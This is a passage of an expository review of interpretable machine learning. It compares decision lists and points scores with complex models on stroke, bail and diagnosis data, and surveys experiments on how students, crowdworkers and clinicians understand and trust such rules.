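### Strokes: a decision list against doctors' points scores

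Letham and colleagues tested their stroke list this way in 2015. About 14% of the patients in their records had a stroke within a year of being diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The researchers split the patients into five groups, built a list from four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had used every group for testing.

To measure accuracy, each patient who had a stroke is paired with each patient who did not. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who had the stroke, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 50%.

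| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over many decision lists | 77.5% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 77.4% |
| Logistic regression | 76.7% |
| Single decision list | 75.6% |
| CHADS2 | 72.1% |
| Single decision tree (two programs, same result) | 70.4% |
| CHA2DS2-VASc, the successor to CHADS2 | 67.7% |

The single list came within two points of the random forest and beat both scores that doctors use, as well as the decision trees. Letham and colleagues put the trees' weaker results down to how programs usually build them, choosing one question at a time from the top, so that a poor early choice can spoil everything below it.

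The list's lead over CHADS2 is less secure than it looks in the table. When the researchers analysed the sexes separately, the list scored 74.7% for women against 71.7% for CHADS2, but 73.8% against 73.0% for men. The men's results varied by about three points from one test group to another, so the 0.8-point gap is little evidence that the list does better for men.

The comparison also favoured the list because it came from the same database of US insurance claims as the patients used to test it. The researchers behind CHADS2 had calibrated their score on 1,733 older patients from a different programme. The list might outperform CHADS2 by less in a hospital that records strokes and paralysis differently. A fairer comparison would test both on patients from somewhere else.

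### Bail and diagnosis: many models, similar accuracy

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared short and long rule-based models with more complex ones. Their bail data covered 86,152 defendants released by US state courts between 1990 and 2009. The models predicted whether a defendant would miss court, commit a non-violent crime, commit a violent crime, or do none of these. The medical data covered 150,743 patients, each with one of six diseases. The scores below use the same scale as the stroke comparison, averaged over the possible outcomes.

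| Model | Bail | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Short decision set (Lakkaraju and colleagues' program) | 69.8 | 61.2 |
| Short decision list (Letham and colleagues' program) | 67.2 | 59.2 |
| Longer decision list from an older program | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Longer decision set from an older program | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Decision tree | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Logistic regression | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| Random forest | 70.9 | 63.9 |
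| Boosted trees, each correcting the errors of those before it | 71.2 | 64.2 |

The short decision set scored about 1.5 points below the best model on bail and 3.6 points below on diagnosis. The short decision list scored about 4 points below on bail and 5.6 below on diagnosis. The best model for diagnosis was itself a decision set, with 38 rules, so the loss on that task came much more from keeping the models short than from writing them as rules.

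None of the models was very accurate. Even the boosted trees ranked bail cases correctly only about seven times in ten. When the recorded facts are such weak predictors of the outcome, a complex model gains little from its complexity, and a short rule can nearly match it while still predicting poorly.

### A bail rule with two facts

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, examined what a short rule could have achieved in court. They had records of 165,000 non-violent cases from 2010 to 2015 in a large US city. In each case, the judge could release the defendant without payment or set bail. The only risk the law there allowed judges to consider was that the defendant would miss court.

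Jung and colleagues built a points score by selecting a few facts that predict the outcome well, fitting a regression to them, then rescaling the weights and rounding them to small whole numbers. With five facts, the score included unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. Housing helps to predict missed court dates, but counting it would penalise poorer defendants. After talking to staff at the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and previous missed court dates.

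| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

One version of the rule releases anyone with three points or fewer. A man of 40 who has missed one date scores 3 and goes home, while a man of 25 with the same record scores 4 and has to post bail. Because there are only two facts, the same rule can be written as a decision list:

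1. If the defendant has never missed a court date, then release.
2. Else if the defendant is aged 51 or over, then release.
3. Else if the defendant has missed only one date and is aged 31 or over, then release.
4. Else set bail.

The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would have released 79%, and that 13.0% would have missed a court date. A random forest given all 64 recorded facts did no better than the two-fact score.

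Jung and colleagues describe this as detaining a third fewer defendants, but that figure is the drop in defendants facing bail, from 31% to 21%, and 45% of those for whom judges set bail were eventually released anyway. The estimate also assumes that judges would follow the rule every time, though the paper cites earlier research in which judges applied such recommendations inconsistently.

Much of the gain comes from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only about half, so a defendant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case. The judges considered missed court dates, but their decisions did not consistently match the risk. They released young defendants who had missed two or more dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

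### Why rounding costs so little

Jung and colleagues also tested their method on 21 public datasets, including records on heart disease, mammograms and credit. On the same scale as before, scores with up to five facts averaged 87%, about the same as logistic regression using every available fact. Random forests averaged 92%, so the extra complexity helped on some problems.

To explain the small loss, they treat a simple score as the full regression score plus some random error. If the full scores follow a bell curve within each outcome group, with the same spread in both, then:

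accuracy of simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(accuracy of full score) / √(1 + γ) )

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The number γ (gamma) is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. Those scores already vary widely, so a little more variation changes few rankings. If the full score is 90% accurate and γ is 0.5, accuracy falls to 85%. In the 21 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would reduce 90% to about 88%.

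The formula compares a simple score with a regression, so it does not cover patterns that a weighted sum misses. On one of the chess datasets, for example, every weighted sum did badly. The three comparisons also used complex models from 2015 to 2020. Random forests and boosted trees were strong choices for tabular data then, but their results do not show how a short rule would compare with the best models of 2026.

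### Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done

A more basic difficulty in calculating what a rule would have achieved is that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues' bail data include only released defendants, so their models were trained with no direct evidence about those kept in jail.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 100 defendants have each missed three court dates. The judge releases only ten, all of whom have steady jobs and relatives in the courtroom, and one of them fails to return. A program given only the missed dates will estimate the risk for the whole group at 10%. But if 40 of the 90 detained defendants would also have failed to return, the true risk is 41%. A rule that released all 100 because of the 10% estimate would lead to 41 failures to return, when only 10 were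 expected.

Jung and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes. Where the judge had done what the rule recommended, they used what really happened. Where the judge had done something else, they used a regression to estimate the chance that the defendant would have missed court. They illustrate the method with five hypothetical defendants:

| Rule recommends | Judge decided | Missed court? | Value used |
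|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | No | 0% |
| Bail | Bail | Yes | 100% |
| Bail | Release | Yes | 70% (estimate if bail had been set) |
| Release | Bail | No | 30% (estimate if released) |
| Release | Release | No | 0% |

The last column averages 40%, which is the estimated rate of missed court dates under the rule. Three of its five values are facts and two are estimates.

Those estimates assume that defendants whose files look the same are equally likely to return to court, whether or not the judge released them. But a judge sees the defendant in person and may notice something that is not in the file. If judges are good at spotting people who will not return, the regression will underestimate the risk of releasing the people they held.

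Jung and colleagues checked this by repeating the calculation separately for each judge's cases. The estimates stayed between about 12% and 14%, including for judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, where most of the outcomes were actually observed.

They also imagined a hidden trait, such as being a sympathetic defendant, that doubled the odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. This typically moved the estimates by about half a percentage point. Tripling the odds instead of doubling them moved the estimates by about one point.

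These checks support the claim that the court could have released many more people without much change in missed dates, but not the claim that fewer people would have missed court. The estimated improvement, from 13.3% to 13.0%, is smaller than the shift a modest hidden trait could cause. The checks also assume that the trait affects every defendant's odds equally. A judge who was very good at recognising a small group of likely absconders could know more than this assumption allows for.

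Medical records have a related problem, because treatment can change the outcome they record. Doctors use scores such as CHADS2 to help decide who should take blood-thinning drugs, and those drugs prevent strokes. If a high score leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the score looks wrong even though it was useful. Letham and colleagues' list used only conditions and drugs recorded before the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so treatment that began afterwards could explain part of its lead over CHADS2.

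## Laboratory experiments with students and online volunteers

To find out whether people can understand a short rule, researchers have to give it to them and ask questions about it. Past records can only show how often the rule would have been right. Most of these experiments have used students and online volunteers, who are easier to recruit than doctors or judges. The students often knew more about formal logic than a typical doctor does, and nobody's health or liberty depended on the participants' answers.

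### Describing a diagnosis from a list or a set

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to decision lists, with 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. All of them already understood "and", "or" and "if-then-else". Each student saw either a decision list or a decision set, both built from the same records of patients with six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote two paragraphs, each describing the patients who would get a particular diagnosis from the model.

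| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

According to the paper's introduction, people were "three times more accurate" at describing a disease from the set, but by these figures they were nearly five times more accurate. The times and word counts for descriptions are less certain, because they cover only the correct ones. The students wrote 94 descriptions, which two evaluators marked as right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the ten on which the evaluators disagreed. If about half of the remaining 84 were based on the list, the 17% that were correct would be only about seven descriptions.

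With both formats, students often explained only one rule when several led to the same diagnosis. Readers of the set also left out conditions. Readers of the list forgot the exclusions implied by earlier rules, and some described one disease by mentioning another. One wrote that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer probably has depression. With either format, most students wrote a loose collection of conditions, as though the order of the rules did not matter. Such a description works well for a set, but for a list it picks out the wrong patients.

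The marking probably favored the set. A correct description of a disease in the list had to include the exclusions from earlier rules, which helps explain why it took 121 words. A complete description from the set should also take the tie-breaker into account, but the marking guidelines do not mention it. The two models also came from different programs and contained different medical facts, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

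In the true-or-false questions, the students judged only whether a few facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. They never had to predict the model's output for a fully described patient. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that people often have to decide with partial information like this. But a list should work best when all the facts are known and the reader can stop early. The results are therefore more relevant to a hospital committee that wants to know which patients a model will label diabetic than to a doctor applying the model to one patient.

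### Lists against trees and tables

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compared a list with a decision tree. They had trained a random forest to predict the risk of diabetes, then produced two post-hoc explanations of it, a tree with 31 nodes (its questions and predictions together) and this list:

1. If age is under 41, then low risk.
2. Else if the patient takes tramadol for moderate or severe pain, then high risk.
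3. Else if the patient takes etodolac for arthritis, then low risk.
4. Else if the patient has high cholesterol and smokes, then high risk.
5. Else if the patient has high blood pressure, then high risk.
6. Else if age is under 53, then low risk.
7. Else if the patient has restless legs syndrome, then low risk.
8. Else if the patient does not have high cholesterol, then low risk.
9. Else high risk.

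Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning each answered five questions about the tree and five similar ones about the list, in random order. They could skip any question they could not answer within a minute or two. They did better with the tree, although it was much larger (*p* = 0.02, so a gap this big would be unlikely by chance).

One question asked what else must be known to apply the list to patients aged 41 to 52 who take arthritis medication. The answer is whether they take tramadol, because line 1 does not apply to them, line 2 is about tramadol, and line 3 settles every remaining case. Only 65% of the students answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Some may have forgotten line 2 and answered that no more information was needed. Others may have overlooked that line 3 settles the remaining cases, and thought that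 smoking and cholesterol still mattered.

In another question, participants chose which patients a hospital should help to quit smoking to reduce their risk. The best of the three answers was patients over 41 with high cholesterol, because smoking appears only on line 4, together with cholesterol. Even this answer is too broad. A 60-year-old smoker with high cholesterol and no other condition is at high risk on line 4. If he quits, he passes lines 5 to 8 and is still at high risk on line 9. By this list, quitting would help a similar patient of 45, who would stop at line 6 with a low risk. To see this, a reader has to trace each patient through the list twice.

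Bastani and colleagues also included a kind of question missing from the Stanford experiment. They asked whether the list puts someone over 53 at high risk if they are otherwise healthy and take no medication. The reader has to go down to line 8 to find that it does not. More than half of the students answered each of the five questions correctly, but the paper does not give a separate score for this question.

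The tree may have done better because it was drawn as a diagram, where a reader follows one branch and can see that the others do not matter. The students saw the list as lines of program code, although any list can also be drawn as a tree. The wording of the questions also had to differ between the two models, and one pair of questions may have been easier for the tree. A second part of the experiment, about balancing a pole on a moving cart, compared a smaller tree with a "decision set", which was in effect a decision list because the instructions said that the topmost matching rule applies. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

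Someone could read the diabetes list correctly and still form a false belief about the random forest, which is Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. Bastani and colleagues checked the correct answers to four of the questions against the forest. All four answers based on the tree were true of the forest, but only three of the four based on the list were.

Trees also did well in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024), in which participants tried to predict what a computer-controlled agent would do. Participants given a tree predicted more of the agent's decisions correctly than those given either of two plain-text explanations. On a separate measure, both trees and explanations written as programs did better than one of the text versions.

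Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared how well people understand trees, rules and decision tables. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, and the reader looks up the one that fits the case. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results: people judging credit applications were more accurate with tables than with trees or rules, and preferred tables. It contrasts this with a 1992 experiment in which people preferred trees to tables for games. The best format may therefore depend on the task.

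Huysmans and colleagues also found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as the models grew. They suggested that a model stops being useful beyond a certain size. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that this pattern was weaker in parts of the experiment. They add that the participants' knowledge of the subject is unknown, so unfamiliarity might explain some of the trouble with larger models. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) later found a clear link between the size of decision trees and how hard they are to use.

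### What makes rules slower to use

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues wrote decision sets by hand and changed one or two features at a time to find out which ones cause difficulty. Comparing two finished models cannot show this. Lage and colleagues repeated the work in 2019 with more kinds of question. Both teams recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

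To prevent participants from relying on what they already knew, the rules concerned imaginary aliens. In one version, the rules recommended food to an alien according to its circumstances. In the other, they recommended invented drugs according to its symptoms. The two versions had the same logical structure. A simplified pair of rules from the food version could read:

- If the alien is coughing or checking the news, then it is "windy".
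- If it is the weekend and "windy", then recommend fruit and grains.

The first rule defines a new concept, and the second uses it. The researchers could also write out the concept's definition inside the second rule: "If it is the weekend and the alien is coughing or checking the news, then recommend fruit and grains." The experiments varied the number of concepts and how they were written, as well as the number of lines, the number of items in each recommendation, and how often a condition was repeated in different lines.

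Narayanan and colleagues asked participants only whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. The table gives the estimated change, in seconds, in the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, drugs | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0* | +1.2 |
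| One more item in each recommendation | +1.3* | +1.7* | +1.6* | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in place | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1* | +0.9* | +1.9* |

An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance, given how many effects the researchers tested. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of extra lines and items were clear only in the food version, but their table of results shows clear effects only in the drug version.

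In the earlier experiment, going from two lines to ten would add about 30 seconds for food and 26 for drugs. New concepts slowed readers in both experiments, and defining them on separate lines slowed them further. Both teams had expected separate definitions to save time, since a definition makes the other rules shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may have found it easier to work through one long line than to look up a definition and then return to the rule that used it.

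The concepts in these experiments were arbitrary, since nothing about coughing suggests wind. Doctors might find it easier to use concepts they already know. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested a similar idea in *How Does Predicate Invention Affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2016), in which people answered questions about a family tree using definitions of relations such as "grandfather". Fürnkranz and colleagues report that meaningful names did not consistently make people faster than meaningless ones. The experiment was small, and family trees are very different from medical charts.

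Repeating a condition made little difference. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about repetition and more about length and new concepts. They also use this result to question the effort that Lakkaraju and colleagues put into avoiding overlap between rules. But repetition is different from overlap, because two rules can both mention smoking without ever fitting the same patient if, for example, one covers people under 50 and the other people over 60.

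Accuracy changed much less than response time. In Narayanan and colleagues' drug version, people made slightly more mistakes as the number of lines grew, and slightly fewer as the number of new concepts grew. The researchers suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people slow down and think more carefully. Lage and colleagues found no clear effect of any of the changes on accuracy. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules would mostly have led to slower answers. When the researchers imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply, and a doctor in a busy clinic may not have the extra time.

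The kind of question mattered more. Lage and colleagues used three:

- **Simulation:** given the alien's circumstances, what do the rules recommend?
- **Verification:** does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- **Counterfactual:** if one fact about the alien changed, would the answer to the verification question change?

People answered simulation questions fastest. Verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. People also made more mistakes on counterfactual questions. In the drug version of the experiment on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. If 90% of people answered a simulation question correctly, about 69% would answer a counterfactual one correctly.

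This supports the idea that applying rules to a single described case is easier than reasoning about them more generally. The counterfactual questions also matter in practice. A patient may want to know whether quitting smoking would change the prediction, and a defendant may ask the same about finding a job. These experiments used decision sets, so they did not measure how much "else" adds to the difficulty.

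The analysis included only participants who had already shown that they could do the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and gave them three practice questions, followed by three more if they made a mistake. The researchers kept only those who got a whole set right, then removed six who had taken more than five minutes over a question, which left 367. They believe that many of the others were rushing to get paid. Some may have found the rules hard, in which case the accuracy figures are too high. In the 2018 experiments, which had only verification questions, 452 of 600 people remained.

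### Whether people find short rules convincing

People may understand a rule and still not believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule "comprehensible" if people can apply it correctly and "plausible" if they are likely to accept it as an explanation. They doubted the common assumption that shorter rules are both more comprehensible and more plausible.

To test this, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada in five online experiments. The experiment on rule length used 1,002 of these judgments. Participants saw two rules with the same prediction and said which seemed more plausible, and how strongly they felt. The rules were about traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of life in cities, film ratings, and whether mushrooms are poisonous. In one pair, the short rule said that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The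 long rule said that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

The researchers chose pairs in which the two rules applied to about the same number of past cases. They measured the link between a rule's length and people's preference for it with Kendall's τ (tau). Tau runs from −1, if people always favour the shorter rule, to 1, if they always favour the longer one.

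| Topic | Pairs of rules | Judgments | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference about length for the other two topics. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules, so a few odd pairs could have greatly affected it.

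Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest several biases that could make longer rules attractive. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. In their 1983 paper, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than simply a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda, and people mistake this resemblance for probability.

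The comparison with rules is imperfect. In Linda's case, the extra detail is part of the claim, so it makes the claim less likely to be true. An extra condition in a rule limits the cases the claim covers. "If a mushroom smells of anise and has broad gills, it is edible" is a more cautious statement than "if a mushroom smells of anise, it is edible", so someone who prefers the longer rule may be reasoning sensibly.

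People may also misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. Readers might likewise think a rule with four conditions covers anything that meets one of them. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions to the entry quiz that required participants to notice that a rule's conditions could not all be true at once. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28).

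With the added questions, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, even though these workers had a good record on earlier tasks. The word "and" appears in nearly every decision list, and many members of the public may not read it the way a programmer does.

In another experiment, people saw how accurate each rule had been and how many films it had covered. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. People tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), and the number of films had no detectable effect on their preference. Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size. If a list gives a risk on every line, a reader may therefore trust a figure based on 50 patients as much as one based on 5,000, even if the number of patients is printed beside it.

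People also liked rules containing at least one condition that seemed relevant to them. For every topic except traffic accidents, the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition predicted their choice better than the average relevance of all its conditions. A doctor might accept a line because it mentions an earlier stroke, without thinking much about the other conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe the conclusion less. In one forensic experiment, people who saw weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty. A condition that adds little could therefore make a good rule less convincing, but Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test this.

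The researchers tested the recognition heuristic, the habit of favouring whatever is familiar. For example, many people think Hong Kong is bigger than Chongqing, which is in fact much larger, because they have heard of Hong Kong. A longer rule has more chances to mention something familiar, so it might appeal to people more. The researchers estimated familiarity from the links between Wikipedia articles, but found no clear connection with people's choices. Earlier work by one of them suggests that people also trust rules whose conditions belong together. People would accept that a city is good to live in if it is a European capital of culture and has many book publishers, but were less convinced when the second condition was that many airlines had been founded there.

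All these judgments were about single rules, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants could not easily tell whether a rule was true. Knowledge of the subject may change what people want. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models easier to understand for data on labour, a subject they were expected to know well, but preferred smaller ones for data on contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. If this also holds for professionals, a cardiologist may be less satisfied than a student with a three-line list about strokes.

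### Scoring lists

In *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2025) propose a model that combines decision lists with points scores. It takes one fact at a time, adds the points for that fact to a total and gives a probability at every step. The user can stop as soon as the probability is high enough for the decision. This would suit a doctor who can check a patient's age immediately but has to wait for a blood test.

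Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2026), in *MSL*, extend the method to decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Their example works out a footballer's position from career statistics:

| Position | Starting points | Shoots often | Plays for long | Passes accurately | Wins many aerial duels | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Midfielder | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
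| Defender | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Goalkeeper | 0 | −3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

To turn the points into probabilities, the model uses

probability of a position = e^(points for that position) / sum of e^(points) over all four positions

Consider a player who takes many shots and wins many aerial duels, but has none of the other characteristics. After the question about shots, he has 2 points as a forward, 3 as a midfielder, 1 as a defender and −3 as a goalkeeper, and the model gives a 66% probability that he is a midfielder. After the question about aerial duels, he has 4 points as a forward and still 3 as a midfielder, so the model now predicts that he is a forward, with a probability of 67%. Unlike a decision list, a scoring list can change its prediction with each new fact, so a user who stops early has to understand that the prediction is provisional.

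Heid and colleagues recruited 31 people online and asked each to guess the positions of ten football players from their statistics, without a scoring list or any other help. The participants were right 63% of the time, whereas a scoring list using twelve facts was right 83% of the time. People who said they knew more about football were not clearly better. The result suggests that a scoring list could help people with this kind of decision if they followed its advice. Heid and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether people understand such lists and when they would stop.

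By contrast, participants did use scoring lists in *Human-AI Co-Construction of Interpretable Predictive Models*, by Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues. Seven academic advisers built their own lists with an interactive program, then estimated students' chances of success with and without one. They knew the subject and had helped choose what went into the model, so the experiment resembles a doctor writing a rule for her own ward more than one receiving a finished rule from a computer scientist.

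## What clinicians say when they are shown rules

In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) showed rules to medical experts and asked how willing they would be to use them in practice. A program had learned the rules from two sets of records, one on dementia screening and the other on the risk of intellectual disability. On average, the experts were more willing to use rules that the researchers had forced to agree with existing medical knowledge. Those rules were also at least as accurate as the others.

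### Rules that count a wrong answer as a good sign

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, describe the dementia work in more detail. In two common screening tests, a doctor asks the patient for the date, for example, and later asks them to recall an address. The doctor adds up the mistakes and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers instead gave a rule-learning program, FOCL, the answer to each question separately, along with the patient's age, sex and years of education. One of its decision lists was:

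1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, then predict "normal".
2. Else if the patient needed to hear the address more than twice before reciting it correctly and is over 86, then predict "normal".
3. Else if the patient has more than 9 years of education and makes fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address, then predict "normal".
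4. Else predict "impaired".

A woman of 70 with eight years of education might know the date and the street but make three mistakes recalling the address. None of the first three lines fits her, so the list predicts "impaired". If she also forgot the date and the street, line 1 would apply and the list would predict "normal". Line 2 is just as odd, since it counts great age and trouble learning the address as signs of health. Four of the list's seven conditions point the wrong way.

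A monotonicity constraint prevents this. It says which direction is bad for a given fact, and requires that a change in that direction never lowers the predicted risk. If x′ is the same patient as x but with a worse answer to one question, then:

risk(x′) ≥ risk(x)

In points scores such as CHADS2, an extra risk factor never lowers a patient's score, because every risk factor adds points. A program that learns decision lists needs an explicit constraint to guarantee the same for its predicted risks.

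FOCL builds a rule one condition at a time, choosing whichever condition best separates the two groups of patients. The researchers told it that mistakes and age point towards impairment and that education points away from it. When writing a rule for "normal", the program could then consider "fewer than two mistakes" but not "more than two mistakes". One list it produced under these limits was:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education and makes fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address, then predict "normal".
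2. Else if the patient has more than 11 years of education and makes fewer than two errors in saying the months backwards, then predict "normal".
3. Else if the patient has more than 17 years of education, then predict "normal".
4. Else predict "impaired".

Limiting the individual conditions is enough to make the whole list obey the constraint. A worse answer can only make a "normal" rule harder to satisfy and an "impaired" rule easier, so it can change a patient's result from "normal" to "impaired" but never the reverse.

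The list can still be unreasonable in other ways. Line 3 predicts "normal" for anyone with 18 years of education, even someone who gets every question wrong.

### Why the constraint cost no accuracy

Pazzani and colleagues ran FOCL 50 times with the constraints and 50 times without, learning from 210 patients each time and testing on another 105. Lists learned with the constraints were right for 90.7% of patients, and lists learned without them for 90.6%. In his lecture slides *Comprehensible Data Mining*, Pazzani puts general practitioners at about 60% on this task and neurologists at about 85%. The average constrained list had 4.30 conditions. The average unconstrained list had 4.65, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way.

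The backward conditions added so little because many of them were probably coincidences. By the time a rule has two or three conditions, few patients still satisfy it, and a chance pattern among those few can look informative. A patient may also guess the date correctly, or someone may record an answer wrongly. Sometimes several conditions separate the patients about equally well, and the program picks the one that happens to score slightly higher. In an earlier experiment, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) found more than 25,000 decision trees that all fitted the same 20 cases.

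Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) argue in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* that, in general, a program with little data needs more knowledge of the subject to reduce the number of models it has to choose from. If the knowledge is correct, the models it excludes are mostly ones that would have done no better on new patients. Incorrect constraints do harm, as Pazzani and colleagues found when they reversed all of theirs, so that age, for example, counted as evidence against dementia, and accuracy fell to 88.1%.

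Some medical measurements, such as body temperature, can be dangerous when either high or low, so FOCL lets its user leave them unconstrained. A strict constraint could also hide a real discovery that contradicts what doctors believe. Pazzani and colleagues acknowledged this risk and planned a softer version that would allow a condition that contradicts doctors' beliefs if no other condition was informative enough.

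### What two neurologists thought of the lists

For the 1997 paper, the researchers printed 16 lists made with the constraints and 16 made without them, each on its own sheet, and shuffled them. Two neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. The lower half of the table shows how strongly their ratings correlated with three features of the lists. A value of 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

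| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Relation to number of backward conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Relation to number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Relation to number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Both neurologists clearly preferred the constrained lists and cared more about backward conditions than about length. But the program had already trimmed all 32 lists, so the ratings are weak evidence of how doctors would react to a long one.

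The second neurologist's ratings are more useful because the first had worked with the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second, who had no connection with the project, was more willing to use the constrained lists than the other lists, but still gave them an average of only 2.38 out of 10. The 2001 paper reports a similar preference on a second medical problem, so the result is less likely to be specific to one dataset.

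Doctors object to backward reasoning in other kinds of model as well as in rules. In *From Computer Data to Human Knowledge*, Pazzani describes a similar experiment with weighted sums, in which a factor that should raise the result sometimes has a negative weight. People were more willing to use equations whose weights had the expected signs, although the equations predicted about equally well. A readable decision list may therefore still put doctors off, and they may notice the problem because they can read the list.

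### Rules compared with other explanations

The two neurologists judged decision lists that were used as the predictive model. More recent studies have mostly asked clinicians about post-hoc explanations, in which a rule or tree only approximates the model. Their results show how clinicians react to rules as a format, but not how they would react to a decision list used as the model.

Doctors say they want explanations of some kind. In a 2020 survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. The survey's scenario was an imaginary calculator that estimated a patient's risk of a blood clot in the lungs and recommended what to do, according to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*. The survey had no question about whether physicians would give up accuracy for an explanation, as *Trading off accuracy and explainability in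 AI decision-making* points out. It therefore does not settle whether a readable model is worth using when a more complex one predicts better.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three kinds of explanation. They recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems, all working in critical care or hospital medicine. A neural network estimated the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The participants saw five realistic but altered patient cases, all of them at high risk, and three explanations of each prediction:

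- **Attribution:** a chart of how much each measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk.
- **Counterfactual:** a set of changes that would take the patient out of the riskiest 5%, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.
- **Rule:** a set of conditions that would probably keep the patient in the riskiest 5% even if every other measurement changed.

One rule required a blood lactate above 1.4 about 20 hours after admission. It also required a heart rate above 92, a breathing rate above 20 and the use of supplemental oxygen, all about 26 hours after admission.

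The participants rated the explanations after each case and again at the end, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. These were their average ratings:

| Statement | When | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
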